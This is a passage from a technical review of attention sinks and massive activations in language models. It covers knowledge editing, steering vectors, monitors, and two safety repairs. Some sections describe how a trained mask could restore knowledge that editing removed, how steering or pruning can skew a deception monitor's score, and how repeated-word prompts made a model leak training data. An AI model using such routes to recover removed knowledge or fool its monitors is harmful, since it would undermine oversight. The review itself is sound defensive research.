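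Sun and colleagues (2024) found massive activations at this model's first full stop or newline, which suggests an explanation. When a prompt begins with a company name ending in "Inc." as its subject, the subject's last token is the first full stop in the text and should be a spike token. The random texts that ROME puts before a subject often contain a full stop too, judging from the examples that Gupta and colleagues print. The subject's full stop is then the second one and does not have massive activations. The two keys would differ for the same reason as in GPT-2-XL, because only one comes from a spike token.

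Several observations fit this explanation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) uses ROME to edit layer 5 of this model, where the massive activations are already present. Yang and colleagues found that the two keys differ in the 21 cases and that using $\bar k$ throughout prevents the collapse. Editing the same facts does no harm in GPT-2-XL, as the explanation predicts, since GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token.

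Mistral-7B is the main evidence against the explanation. It also has massive activations at punctuation, yet the 21 edits raised its perplexity from 51.75 to at most 52.19. The explanation could still be right if Mistral-7B treats a second full stop like the first, because both keys would then be abnormal in the same way and the denominator would stay large. Nobody seems to have checked this. LLaMA2-7B is also a difficulty for the explanation, because its first-token keys are not bunched together as they are in GPT-2-XL. Spikes may therefore affect keys differently in LLaMA2-7B, although its collapse without the beginning-of-sequence token shows that a first-token key can cause the mismatch there too.

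No direct test of the link appears to have been published, so it remains an inference. A simple test would compute $\bar k$ for the 21 subjects twice, once from prefixes with a full stop and once from prefixes with neither a full stop nor a newline. If massive activations are responsible, the mixed formula should ruin the model only with the first set. With the second set, the subject's full stop would be a spike token in both keys, so the denominator should return to normal.

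### Successful edits draw attention to the subject

An edit can leave perplexity unchanged and still distort the model's knowledge of the edited subject. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited 1,683 facts in GPT-J one at a time, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location to New York. In the first two rows of the table, the score is how often the model rates the new answer as more likely. In the other rows, it is how often the model rates the true answer as more likely than the one the edit introduced. The last column shows the effect of a remedy described below.

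| Question | Before editing | After ROME | ROME with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 20.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| The same fact, reworded | 17.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| The location of the Louvre | 82.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| The color of the Eiffel Tower | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| The location of the Louvre, after a sentence that puts the Eiffel Tower in New York | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |

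The edited model seems to answer questions about other subjects correctly until the edited subject appears in the text. It then tends to give the new answer, "New York", whatever the question. Some attention heads in the middle and upper layers attend far more to the subject's last token than they did before the edit, and so attend less to the words that determine what the question is about. These heads pass on the new answer, whereas a head that attends to an ordinary attention sink can add almost nothing.

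To test whether attention causes the errors, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one of the two failing tests and by 90% on the other. During the search for $v_*$, their remedy penalizes heads whose attention to the subject exceeds that of every head in the same layer of the original model. The remedy helps, but most of the damage to the subject's other properties remains.

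Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that edits work through this over-attention. They measured how much each block adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2-XL, editing raised the edited block's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention blocks in later layers also added much more. In the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the change at the edited layer was modest, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. In both models, feed-forward blocks after the edited layer behaved much the same for old and new facts.

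Cao and colleagues also found that attention in the middle and later layers contributes most to promoting the new answer, while feed-forward blocks help suppress the old one. They saw the same pattern when they supplied the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so it may occur whenever these models change an answer, not only after weight edits. However, a single edit in GPT-2-XL by Benz and colleagues suggests that the model processes edited facts differently from learned ones. When asked where Elon Musk was born, the original model began to favor South Africa around layer 39 of 48. After an edit that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate in layer 24.

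These measurements don't show whether an edit needs over-attention to succeed. Wang and colleagues restored normal attention only for questions where the edit caused errors. A more informative test would restore it for questions about the edited fact itself. If the old answer came back while the edited weights stayed in place, over-attention would be the mechanism of the edit and not just a side effect.

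### The old fact can return

Holmov and colleagues provide the best evidence that the old fact survives. They trained a single mask, a fixed pattern that sets some weights of an edited matrix to zero, to make models prefer the original answers again across 3,000 different edits. They then applied it to edits of 1,700 other facts. They tested edits made with ROME and with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. The table shows how often the model again preferred the old answer to the new one.

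| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed | Weights zeroed in the edited layer (ROME / MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 82% | 74% | 10.0% / 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 79% | 78% | 10.0% / 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 70% | 15.3% / 7.9% |

The mask cannot have learned the 1,700 facts, because they were not in its training data. It also only deletes some of the edited weights, without restoring the original ones. The old answers must therefore come from information that the edit left in the model. This is plausible because ROME changes one matrix and leaves every other layer unchanged.

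The claim that all edits share one necessary mechanism is less well supported. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights structurally necessary, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The mask also removed both the unusually strong signal at the edited layer and the later over-attention, so the experiment cannot show which of the two sustains an edit.

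A suitable prompt can sometimes bring back the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put text about the old answer, such as its Wikipedia summary, before the question. With this summary in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME and 73% after AlphaEdit, a newer method, although both methods had scored 100% on the question alone. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers built the test set from cases in which edited models had reverted.

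Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to particular heads in later layers. When they set the output of those heads to zero in the model edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%. They concluded that the heads contain the original knowledge. But every prompt of this kind also contains the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the text. The mask experiment is stronger evidence that the original knowledge survives editing, because its prompts do not supply the answer.

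The difference between suppressing and erasing a fact is crucial for dangerous knowledge, because a model that gives a harmless answer to the question used for the edit may still contain what the editor wanted to remove. Xie and colleagues found similar heads in models that had gone through unlearning, and quantization can bring unlearned material back, as described earlier. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that edits are also fragile when someone fine-tunes the model.

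Anyone who can download the weights has more options. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify the layer that an editor changed. An attacker might also make thousands of harmless edits to the released model, train a mask on them and apply it to the edited layer to try to recover the dangerous fact. Holmov and colleagues present their mask as a defense that could undo malicious edits or block new ones, but an attacker could use it this way too. Their experiments used simple facts with short answers, so we can't tell from them how well a mask would recover a long technical procedure. Still, the results show that an edited model's failure to give the old answer is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

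## Steering with added vectors

Massive activations can distort a steering vector if they enter the averages that researchers use to compute it. They also mean that adding the vector to a spike token barely changes it. Many methods avoid both problems because they read and steer tokens near the end of the prompt, where massive activations are rare. Steering can also make a model lose much of its reasoning ability, apparently because it changes which tokens the attention heads attend to.

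### How researchers make a steering vector

The usual method starts with pairs of texts. One text in each pair shows a behavior, such as politeness, and the other does not. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the standard formula. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the residual-stream vectors for pair $i$ at some layer, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right).$$

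Anything the two sides share cancels out. Adding $cv$ to the residual stream pushes the model towards the behavior if $c$ is positive and away from it if $c$ is negative.

Methods differ in which tokens they read and which they steer. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, read one of the last tokens of each prompt and steer every token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) averages over all the tokens of a prompt and steers each token during generation.

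### Chance differences in one dimension

Suppose someone computes a steering vector for LLaMA2-7B from spike tokens. Over 100 sequences, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the largest massive activation had a standard deviation of 141. With 100 unrelated texts on each side, the difference between the two averages then varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$141\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{100}} \approx 20.$$

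An ordinary token with 4,096 entries near 0.2 has a length of only about 13. Chance differences in all the ordinary dimensions would have a combined length of roughly 3 to 5, so this one dimension would dominate the steering vector even if the two sets of texts did not differ meaningfully. Reducing the chance difference in that dimension to 1 would take about 40,000 texts in each set.

This calculation is illustrative and does not measure a published steering vector. The vectors of real ordinary tokens are somewhat longer than 13, because some of their entries are well above 0.2. More importantly, Sun and colleagues had switched off the beginning-of-sequence token, so the first token varied between texts. Ruscio and colleagues kept it on in Llama-3.2-3B. In the middle layers, its vector had a length of about 593, some 14 times the typical length, but was identical across eight prompts. Subtracting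 one average from the other cancels a constant vector like this.

A spike token's contribution to the steering vector no longer cancels if a method averages over all the tokens of each prompt and the prompts differ in length. A spike token with magnitude 3,000 contributes 60 to the average of a 50-token prompt and 50 to that of a 60-token prompt. If the polite texts have 50 tokens and the others have 60, the steering vector gains a component of magnitude 10 that is unrelated to politeness, and adding more texts of the same kind won't remove it.

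Existing checks can detect the chance differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that differences between pairs partly cancel when they point in conflicting directions, which leaves a short and unreliable average. If only chance separates the two sides, the average of 100 differences is about a tenth as long as a typical single difference. *Sweep Less, Steer More* measures how well the two groups separate along the steering vector with an index, $d'$. In the example above, the groups would be about 20/141, or 0.14, standard deviations apart.

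Neither check would reliably catch the effect of prompt length, because that effect is consistent across pairs. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes a more suitable kind of test, which plants an irrelevant topic direction in the data and measures how closely the steering vector aligns with it. Someone could do the same with prompt length and the dimensions that hold massive activations.

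### Spike tokens hardly turn

If a steering vector is perpendicular to a token's vector $h$, adding it turns $h$ by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert cv\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

A steering vector of length 10 turns an ordinary token of length 13 by about 38 degrees, but a spike token of length 3,000 by only 0.2 degrees. A vector would need a length of 2,300 to turn the spike token by 38 degrees. Since normalization discards length, the angle largely determines how much the next block's input changes.

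The effect of steering on the first token therefore depends on the layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues measured the length of the first token's vector as 20 at layer 0 and 594 at layer 5. The same steering vector would turn it by 27 degrees at layer 0 and by 1 degree at layer 5. Steering before the spike forms could even prevent it.

Ordinary tokens are more vulnerable to a contaminated steering vector. If the steering vector happens to have a value of 20 in a spike dimension, adding it increases the length of an ordinary token's vector from 13 to about 24. Normalization then shrinks all the token's other entries by almost half.

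Some methods adjust the steering strength for each token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* makes it proportional to the length of the token's vector, which would rotate a spike token as far as an ordinary one and could destroy its nearly constant key. Steering only during generation should leave the first token unchanged. Other methods rotate a token's vector without changing its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that first tokens in Llama and Qwen models have their own range of lengths, and concludes that such methods should preserve each token's length instead of imposing a common one. The next block would process a spike token cut to length 13 the same way as the original, but the ordinary updates that followed would soon rotate it away from its usual direction.

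### Steering can reroute attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace much of the ability that models lose under steering to changes in attention. They studied a method that adds a vector $r$, at strength $\lambda$, to every query in a head. This changes the score for token $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Adding a vector $r$ to a query changes attention only if $r\cdot k_j$ differs between tokens, because softmax ignores a change that is the same for every token's score. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key has no effect on attention, since it changes all the scores for a given query equally.

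Luo and colleagues divide the tokens in each head's context into two groups. The "focus" tokens are the smallest set that receives 80% of the head's attention, and the rest are "tail" tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking answers and checked each head at each step of generation. In 31% of cases, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention, and in 10% they lost at least 25.

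The steered model also made errors that fit this account. When a problem included the cost of a pizza delivery, $15, the model answered that the cost was not provided. Accuracy on 100 word problems fell from 75% to 53%, and 11% of answers wrongly claimed that information was missing.

The obvious remedy is to remove every part of $r$ that changes relative scores, but this removes the steering too. The behavior largely disappeared once Luo and colleagues had removed the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in keys. Their own method, SKOP, is more selective:

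1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record the keys of focus and tail tokens in each head.
2. Find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared differences between focus keys and tail keys.
3. Remove these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads where it would disturb those differences most.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering should increase truthfulness without changing the abilities measured in the other columns.

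| Steering | Truthfulness | Word problems | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Residual stream | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Queries | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
| Queries, with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

Luo and colleagues chose the strength that changed behavior most, so a lower strength would do less damage. Weakening the vector does not fully explain SKOP's success. When they shortened the vector by the same amount in the same heads and kept its direction, truthfulness was about the same as with SKOP, but the average score on two ability tests was 36.4, compared with 62.6 for SKOP.

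SKOP also preserved accuracy better than query steering in longer texts. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

### What happens to attention sinks

Luo and colleagues treat sinks like any other focus token, which complicates the interpretation. Any set of tokens that holds 80% of the attention must include every token with more than 20%. Gu and colleagues found that the first token passes 20% in nearly every head of LLaMA3-8B on short texts, so it is probably a focus token in most heads. It is the only focus token in any head that gives it 80%.

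A loss of focus can therefore mean that an idle head has become active, not that it has stopped attending to relevant words. If a sink's share of the head's attention falls from 99% to 89%, the share of all other tokens rises from 1% to 11%, and a head that added almost nothing may now add a large vector.

*SinkRouter* (2026) notes that how much attention a sink gets depends on the direction of the query. Steering could therefore weaken or strengthen the sink. In the earlier example, a sink with a score of 0 competed with 1,000 tokens that scored −10 each and got 96% of the attention. Its share falls to 52% if steering raises those tokens' scores by 3, and rises to 99.8% if steering lowers them by 3.

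SKOP probably keeps the sink's share of attention steadier, because it also removes directions that separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. Measuring that share separately would show how much of the lost ability comes from idle heads that become active. The false claims about missing information suggest that at least some heads lost attention to real content.

Residual-stream steering is harder to analyze because it changes queries, keys and values together. Its intended effect seems to depend little on attention scores. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the scores at their unsteered levels in three chat models, steering performance dropped by only 8.83%. The vectors acted mainly through attention values and feed-forward blocks. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 study of reasoning, one late-layer vector worked equally well whether the researchers added it before or after attention.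 Rerouting attention could still cause the loss of general ability, which was greatest with residual-stream steering in the table above. Testing general ability with frozen attention scores would help show whether it does.

The formulas suggest that sinks also limit residual-stream steering. When the same vector is added at every token, normalization makes the resulting change about 200 times smaller at a spike token than at an ordinary one. Because a head's output is an average of the values weighted by attention, a head that gives 80% of its attention to a spike token would pass on only about a fifth of the steering. The spike token's key would also hardly change while the ordinary keys shifted, so attention could move between the sink and the rest of the text. The studies above do not test these predictions.

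### Changing the first token

Adding an ordinary steering vector to the first token after the spike has formed should have little effect, even though that token draws so much attention. With 80% of the attention, it would pass on only about as much of the steering as an ordinary token with 0.4%.

Larger changes can create or remove attention sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) describes experiments on a Llama model that transcribes speech from sound and video. Rotating an ordinary token's vector towards that of the beginning-of-sequence token turned it into a sink with massive activations. Rotating the vectors of two existing sinks towards those of nearby ordinary tokens removed both the sinks and their massive activations. A strong steering vector that happened to point in the sink's direction might therefore create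 new sinks.

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first (beginning-of-sequence) token attend to the whole prompt at one layer while the model reads it, so that the token's vector carries information about the prompt instead of being fixed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this vector was enough to identify which of 500 prompts the model had read, with up to 97% accuracy. Attention to the token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with step-by-step prompting alone, the average score rose from 77.3 to 78.6 in Qwen and from 56.2 to 60.9 in Llama.

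The first token can therefore depend on the text without the model collapsing, as it does when someone deletes that token's massive activations. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each model and test. Their comparison with ZeroTuning, which rescales attention to the first token, is also puzzling. ZeroTuning's options included a factor of 1, which changes nothing, yet it scored almost 7 points below plain step-by-step prompting on one test of Qwen3-VL-8B.

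### Prefix steering starts at the end of the prompt

In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu tested in *One Token Can Be Enough* whether steering needs to continue throughout an answer. Their "prefix steering" starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a few tokens, so it leaves the stored keys and values of the sink, the prompt's first token, unchanged.

Experiments on four Qwen and OLMo models covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two kinds of answer formatting. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token while preserving more of the models' general ability. It also influenced the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Prompting still worked well for sentiment, politeness and one of the formats.

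A short intervention may need to be stronger. If a head attends to the steered tokens $S$ with weights $a_i$, Zhu and Zhu calculate that steering only token $j$ has about the same effect on the head's output at strength

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

Steering only one of 128 equally attended tokens would therefore require a strength of 12.8 to match the output of steering all of them at 0.1. Matching the output this way does not necessarily give the best balance between controlling the model and preserving its abilities.

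Their theory also compares placing a prompt before the text with steering the first input token, but it leaves out normalization. With normalization, if that token already carries a spike, the steering vector would have to be hundreds of times longer than for an ordinary token to have the same effect.

The experiments do not show why the effect lasts. In one example, the researchers steered only the last prompt token, and the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse a dangerous request. The steering may have changed a lasting internal state, or the model may have continued from its own first word.

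### Outlier dimensions distort similarity measures

Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, but one dimension with very large variation can make unrelated directions look alike. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that dimension 788 of Llama-3.1-8B holds 32% of the variance in the residual stream, and dimension 458 of Qwen2.5-7B holds 59%. To measure chance similarity, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same variation as the activations. The top 5% of pairs had cosine similarities above 0.90 in Llama, 0.995 in Qwen, and 0.26 in OLMo-3, which has no dominant dimension. A similarity of 0.9 between two steering vectors in Qwen would therefore be little evidence that they are related.

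The remedy is to exclude sink tokens and divide each dimension by its standard deviation. Reblitz-Richardson measures the effect with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction. Standardizing raised the ratio from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen.

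Reblitz-Richardson places the outlier at content positions, the tokens of the request itself, whereas Llama's refusal decision appears at a control token at the end of the prompt. Standardizing hardly changed the results at that token, which is good evidence that massive activations do not contaminate every steering vector.

The 32% figure may not describe content positions. A dimension with 32% of the variance limits the participation ratio to about 10, but Reblitz-Richardson also reports ratios of 27 and 97 for content positions in Llama. The 32% probably comes from a different sample of tokens, perhaps one that includes spike tokens.

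Spike tokens can also reverse an analysis's conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measures the similarity of models' representations and compares it with a reference value. Gemma-3-12B scored 17% above the reference with the first token included and unscaled, but 27% to 42% below it in the control analyses. Scaling every token's representation to the same length was enough to reverse the result.

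### Probes and monitors

Accurate linear probes at a layer are not enough to show that steering will work well there. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes to recognize grammatical features, such as tense, in 25 models. In the middle layers of some models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, a few dimensions with values of up to about 8,000 accounted for nearly all the variance. Probes remained accurate in those layers, but steering became less effective. A probe can give a huge dimension a tiny weight and use the others, whereas a steering vector has to change the token's whole vector.

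A probe's negative result can also be misleading. At the decision token of OLMo-3, the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimensionality, is only 14.7. Directions known to represent moral content overlapped with one another less than random directions did, so low overlap there doesn't mean that moral content is absent. Reblitz-Richardson recommends checking that a test can detect a known signal at the chosen token before interpreting a negative result.

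Monitors are probes that run while people use a model and flag, for instance, signs of deception. A monitor that averages over all tokens can be affected by a text's length, for the same reason that a steering vector made that way can. A monitor that reads only a late token avoids this problem but can miss signals elsewhere in the text.

Editing the model can also invalidate a monitor. Suppose a monitor gives weight 0.01 to a dimension with a massive activation of 2,557. The activation adds a constant of about 26 to the monitor's score at that token, and the alarm threshold allows for this. If pruning shrinks the activation by 75%, the score falls by about 19 even though the text has not changed. Rotating the residual stream for quantization also requires applying the same rotation to the monitor's weights.

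Steering can change a monitor's score without changing the model's behavior. If a linear monitor with weights $w$ reads the layer where the model adds the steering vector $cv$, its score changes by $c\,w\cdot v$. An honesty monitor's score could therefore rise just because the vector was added. Judging the steered model by its answers avoids this error.

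## Safety repairs that act on attention sinks

Two published repairs act on attention sinks to make language models safer. One stops long runs of a repeated word from creating false sinks, and experiments on individual neurons support the explanation behind it. The other lowers the rate of harmful answers after someone fine-tunes a model on harmful examples, but the evidence that sinks cause the harm is weak.

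### Why a repeated word can derail a model

Some language models drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. Nasr and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and found that it could make ChatGPT reveal memorized training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the drift to the circuit that creates attention sinks.

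The first token becomes a sink because its unmixed attention output sets off an early feed-forward block. A long run of one word has a similar effect even after ordinary text. Suppose $k$ other tokens come before $n$ copies of a token with value vector $v$. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most $\delta$, each earlier token gets a weight of at most $e^\delta/n$. The head's output for the last copy then satisfies

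$$\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j v_j - v \Big\rVert \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. As $n$ grows, the output approaches $v$, which is what the token would produce if it stood alone. Rotary position embedding does not prevent this, because it changes only queries and keys.

Yona and colleagues prove that the same convergence occurs through any number of layers. In later layers it can be very slow, because an existing sink makes $\delta$ large. But the failure requires convergence only in the first layer, whose output triggers the feed-forward block.

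In the first layer of LLaMA2-7B, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so heads attend more to other tokens. The output for an ordinary later token therefore mixes in information from those tokens, but the layer does not distinguish a first token from one preceded by many copies of itself. This first-layer arrangement is specific to LLaMA2-7B, but Yona and colleagues found neurons in four models that amplify both first tokens and repeated ones.

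| Model | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3 | 7003 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2 | 7310, 8572 |

The sink neurons in Llama-7B and LLaMA2-7B are the ones other researchers linked to massive activations. When Yona and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the vectors of first tokens and repeated tokens both became much shorter. This is good evidence that the same neurons produce the real sink and the false ones.

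The link between false sinks and leaked training data is less clear. Yona and colleagues show an output from the open model Pythia-12B that paraphrases a web page in its training data, which is weaker evidence of memorization than an exact copy. They also found that some words do not create sinks no matter how often they appear.

### A patch that keeps the real sink

Zeroing the sink neuron would also remove the sink that the model needs. The patch for LLaMA2-7B therefore treats the first token differently from all others:

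1. Leave neuron 7890 unchanged at the first token.
2. While the model reads the prompt, record the neuron's value at the second token and give every later token the same value.
3. During generation, give each new token that value too.

The published code applies this to the neuron's up value. A repeated word can still open the neuron's gate, but the neuron's output can no longer grow with the square of its input. The code does not change the second sink neuron, 10411.

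The patch acts on the cause. A filter that rejects repeated words would be simpler, but it would miss some texts, because Yona and colleagues found that some texts without exact repetition activate the same neurons. The table shows how the patch changed scores on five tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama-7B | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
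| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for LLaMA2-7B, but Mistral-7B got worse on all five tests, which suggests that the patch does it small but real harm. The patch may suppress Mistral-7B's massive activations at punctuation marks along with the false sinks. It could also suppress the second spike token in LLaMA2-7B, yet that model's scores barely changed. Either that spike matters little or neuron 10411 helps to preserve it.

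Yona and colleagues did not run these tests on Llama 3, although it has the same kind of circuit. None of the tests requires a long written answer, the kind of task where removing sink heads did the most damage. They also did not measure refusal or how often the patch prevents a leak. Their only evidence that the patch stops the drift is a few example outputs.

The patch also assumes that the second token of a text is not a spike token, which is not always true. An average value measured in advance would be a safer reference. The patch does not change how attention is computed, so a long run of copies still outweighs the text before it.

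### Surgery and sink divergence

When a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, the model may stop refusing harmful requests if some of the examples pair such requests with compliant answers. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a defense that uses attention sinks during fine-tuning.

They define the sink token $k$ as the token that receives the most attention in total, summed over all heads. The sink value of head $h$ is the average attention that the other tokens in a text $X$ of $T$ tokens give it:

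$$\alpha_h(X) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i\neq k} A_{h,k,i}(X),$$

where $A_{h,k,i}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $k$. The sink divergence compares two sets of texts:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r).$$

Here $X_m$ contains harmful requests with harmful answers, and $X_r$ contains harmful requests with refusals. If a head gives the sink 60% of its attention on $X_m$ and 50% on $X_r$, its sink divergence is +0.10. About half of the heads have a positive sink divergence and half a negative one.

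Surgery adds a penalty for positive values to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $f(w)$:

$$\min_w\; f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\max(0, d_h),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of all heads. With the usual setting of $\lambda = 300$, an average penalty of only 0.01 per head adds 3 to the loss. At each step, the provider calculates $f$ from the customer's data and $d_h$ from its own collection of harmful answers and refusals. The method adds about three minutes to an 11-minute training run.

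Liu and colleagues tested Surgery on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the standard test, the customer's data has 1,000 examples, of which 90% are school-level word problems and 10% are harmful. The next table shows what percentage of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers to new harmful requests were unsafe.

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of six other defenses | Surgery | Gain over the best |
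|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.60 | 14.80 | 8.90 | 5.90 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 20.75 | 9.50 | 11.25 |
| SorryBench | 30.91 | 22.50 | 12.95 | 9.55 |

HarmBench and SorryBench provide better evidence than the first benchmark, because that benchmark, the harmful training examples and the provider's collection all come from BeaverTails. Accuracy on word problems was 68.5%, compared with 64.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

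Surgery's advantage varies between models. On BeaverTails, it was again 5.90 points for Qwen2.5-14B but only 1.30 for Gemma2-9B. With Gemma2-9B, the closest competing method also solved more word problems (80.4% compared with 77.1%), so Surgery's overall advantage there is doubtful.

The results also depend on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers 23.3% of the time and solved only 6.2% of the word problems. AsFT, a rival defense, did better at that rate, with 19.3% unsafe answers and 71.7% of problems solved. With a rate ten times lower, Surgery cut unsafe answers to 1.5%, but the model learned little and solved only 19.4% of the problems. Raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 slightly helped Llama3-8B but increased unsafe answers in Qwen2.5-14B from 11.3% to 22.2%. *Antidote*, which proposes a repair after fine-tuning, also reports that a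 high learning rate or many passes through the data can defeat existing defenses.

### Do these heads cause the harm?

Liu and colleagues argue that heads with a positive sink divergence play a causal role in learning harmful behavior. Part of their evidence is a correlation. When they raised the share of harmful examples from 0 to 50% under Lisa, a rival defense, the number of these heads rose from 553 to 580. The net increase was under 3% of Llama3-8B's 1,024 heads, and it could be a result of the harmful training rather than the mechanism behind it.

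*Surgery* also describes a more direct test, in which the outputs of some heads were set to zero after fine-tuning, but it reports the result inconsistently. According to the introduction, the figure caption and the statement of the hypothesis, disabling heads with a positive divergence makes the model less harmful. One sentence in the main text states the opposite, probably by mistake, because the next sentence concludes that these heads contribute to harmful behavior. The lay summary of the conference version also fits the first account, since it divides heads into "safe-associated" and "harmful-associated" groups.

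Even on that reading, the experiment does not establish the causal claim. *Panacea*, which proposes another repair for fine-tuned models, reports that random changes to the weights can reduce harmful behavior but also worsen performance on the task the model was fine-tuned for. Disabling heads might therefore reduce harmful answers just by damaging the model. However, Liu and colleagues report that disabling the heads with a negative divergence made the model more harmful, which general damage alone would not explain.

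But a few important heads could produce this contrast under almost any split. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* found that disabling a single head can make a chat model answer far more harmful requests. A random split into two groups would put that head in one of them. Disabling that group would make the model more harmful, while disabling the other might make it less harmful by damaging the model generally. Repeating the test with many random splits would show whether the sign of the sink divergence matters.

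An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the choice of measure may not matter much. Liu and colleagues replaced sink divergence with a measure that ignores attention and compares the size of each head's activations on harmful answers and refusals. The two measures put 508 of the 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B into different groups, about as many as expected if the measures were unrelated. Yet penalizing the new measure worked almost as well, with 9.4% unsafe answers compared with 8.9% for Surgery, and slightly higher accuracy on word problems. The gap in unsafe answers was wider in Gemma2-9B, at 11.6% compared with 8.2%. Much of the benefit in Llama3-8B may therefore come from training the model to process harmful answers and refusals differently, whichever measure is used.

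Surgery also lowered unsafe answers from 15.1% to 5.5% when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, so the penalty seems to act partly as safety training in its own right.

The no-op account makes the method harder to explain. Surgery pushes heads to give the sink less attention in harmful answers than in refusals. If attention to a sink makes a head do less, heads should then be more active on harmful answers than on refusals. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, describe a second kind of sink, which gathers information from the whole text and passes it on. Attention to such a sink could help a model refuse, but this cannot explain the method if the sink is Llama 3's beginning-of-sequence token, which cannot gather information from the text after it.

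Part of the measured divergence could also come from answer length. Later tokens in a longer text have more tokens to attend to, which can change the sink's average share of attention. Comparing harmful answers and refusals of equal length would rule this out.

### The risk of building a safeguard on a shared part

Both repairs work with the sink instead of deleting it, much as Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers in vision models without removing them. The patch protects the sink better because it leaves the first token alone. Surgery's penalty depends only on the difference between two sink values, so it would stay at zero even if a head's sink weakened equally in both sets of texts. Liu and colleagues measured unsafe answers and accuracy on the customer's task, but not general ability or how often the model refuses harmless requests.

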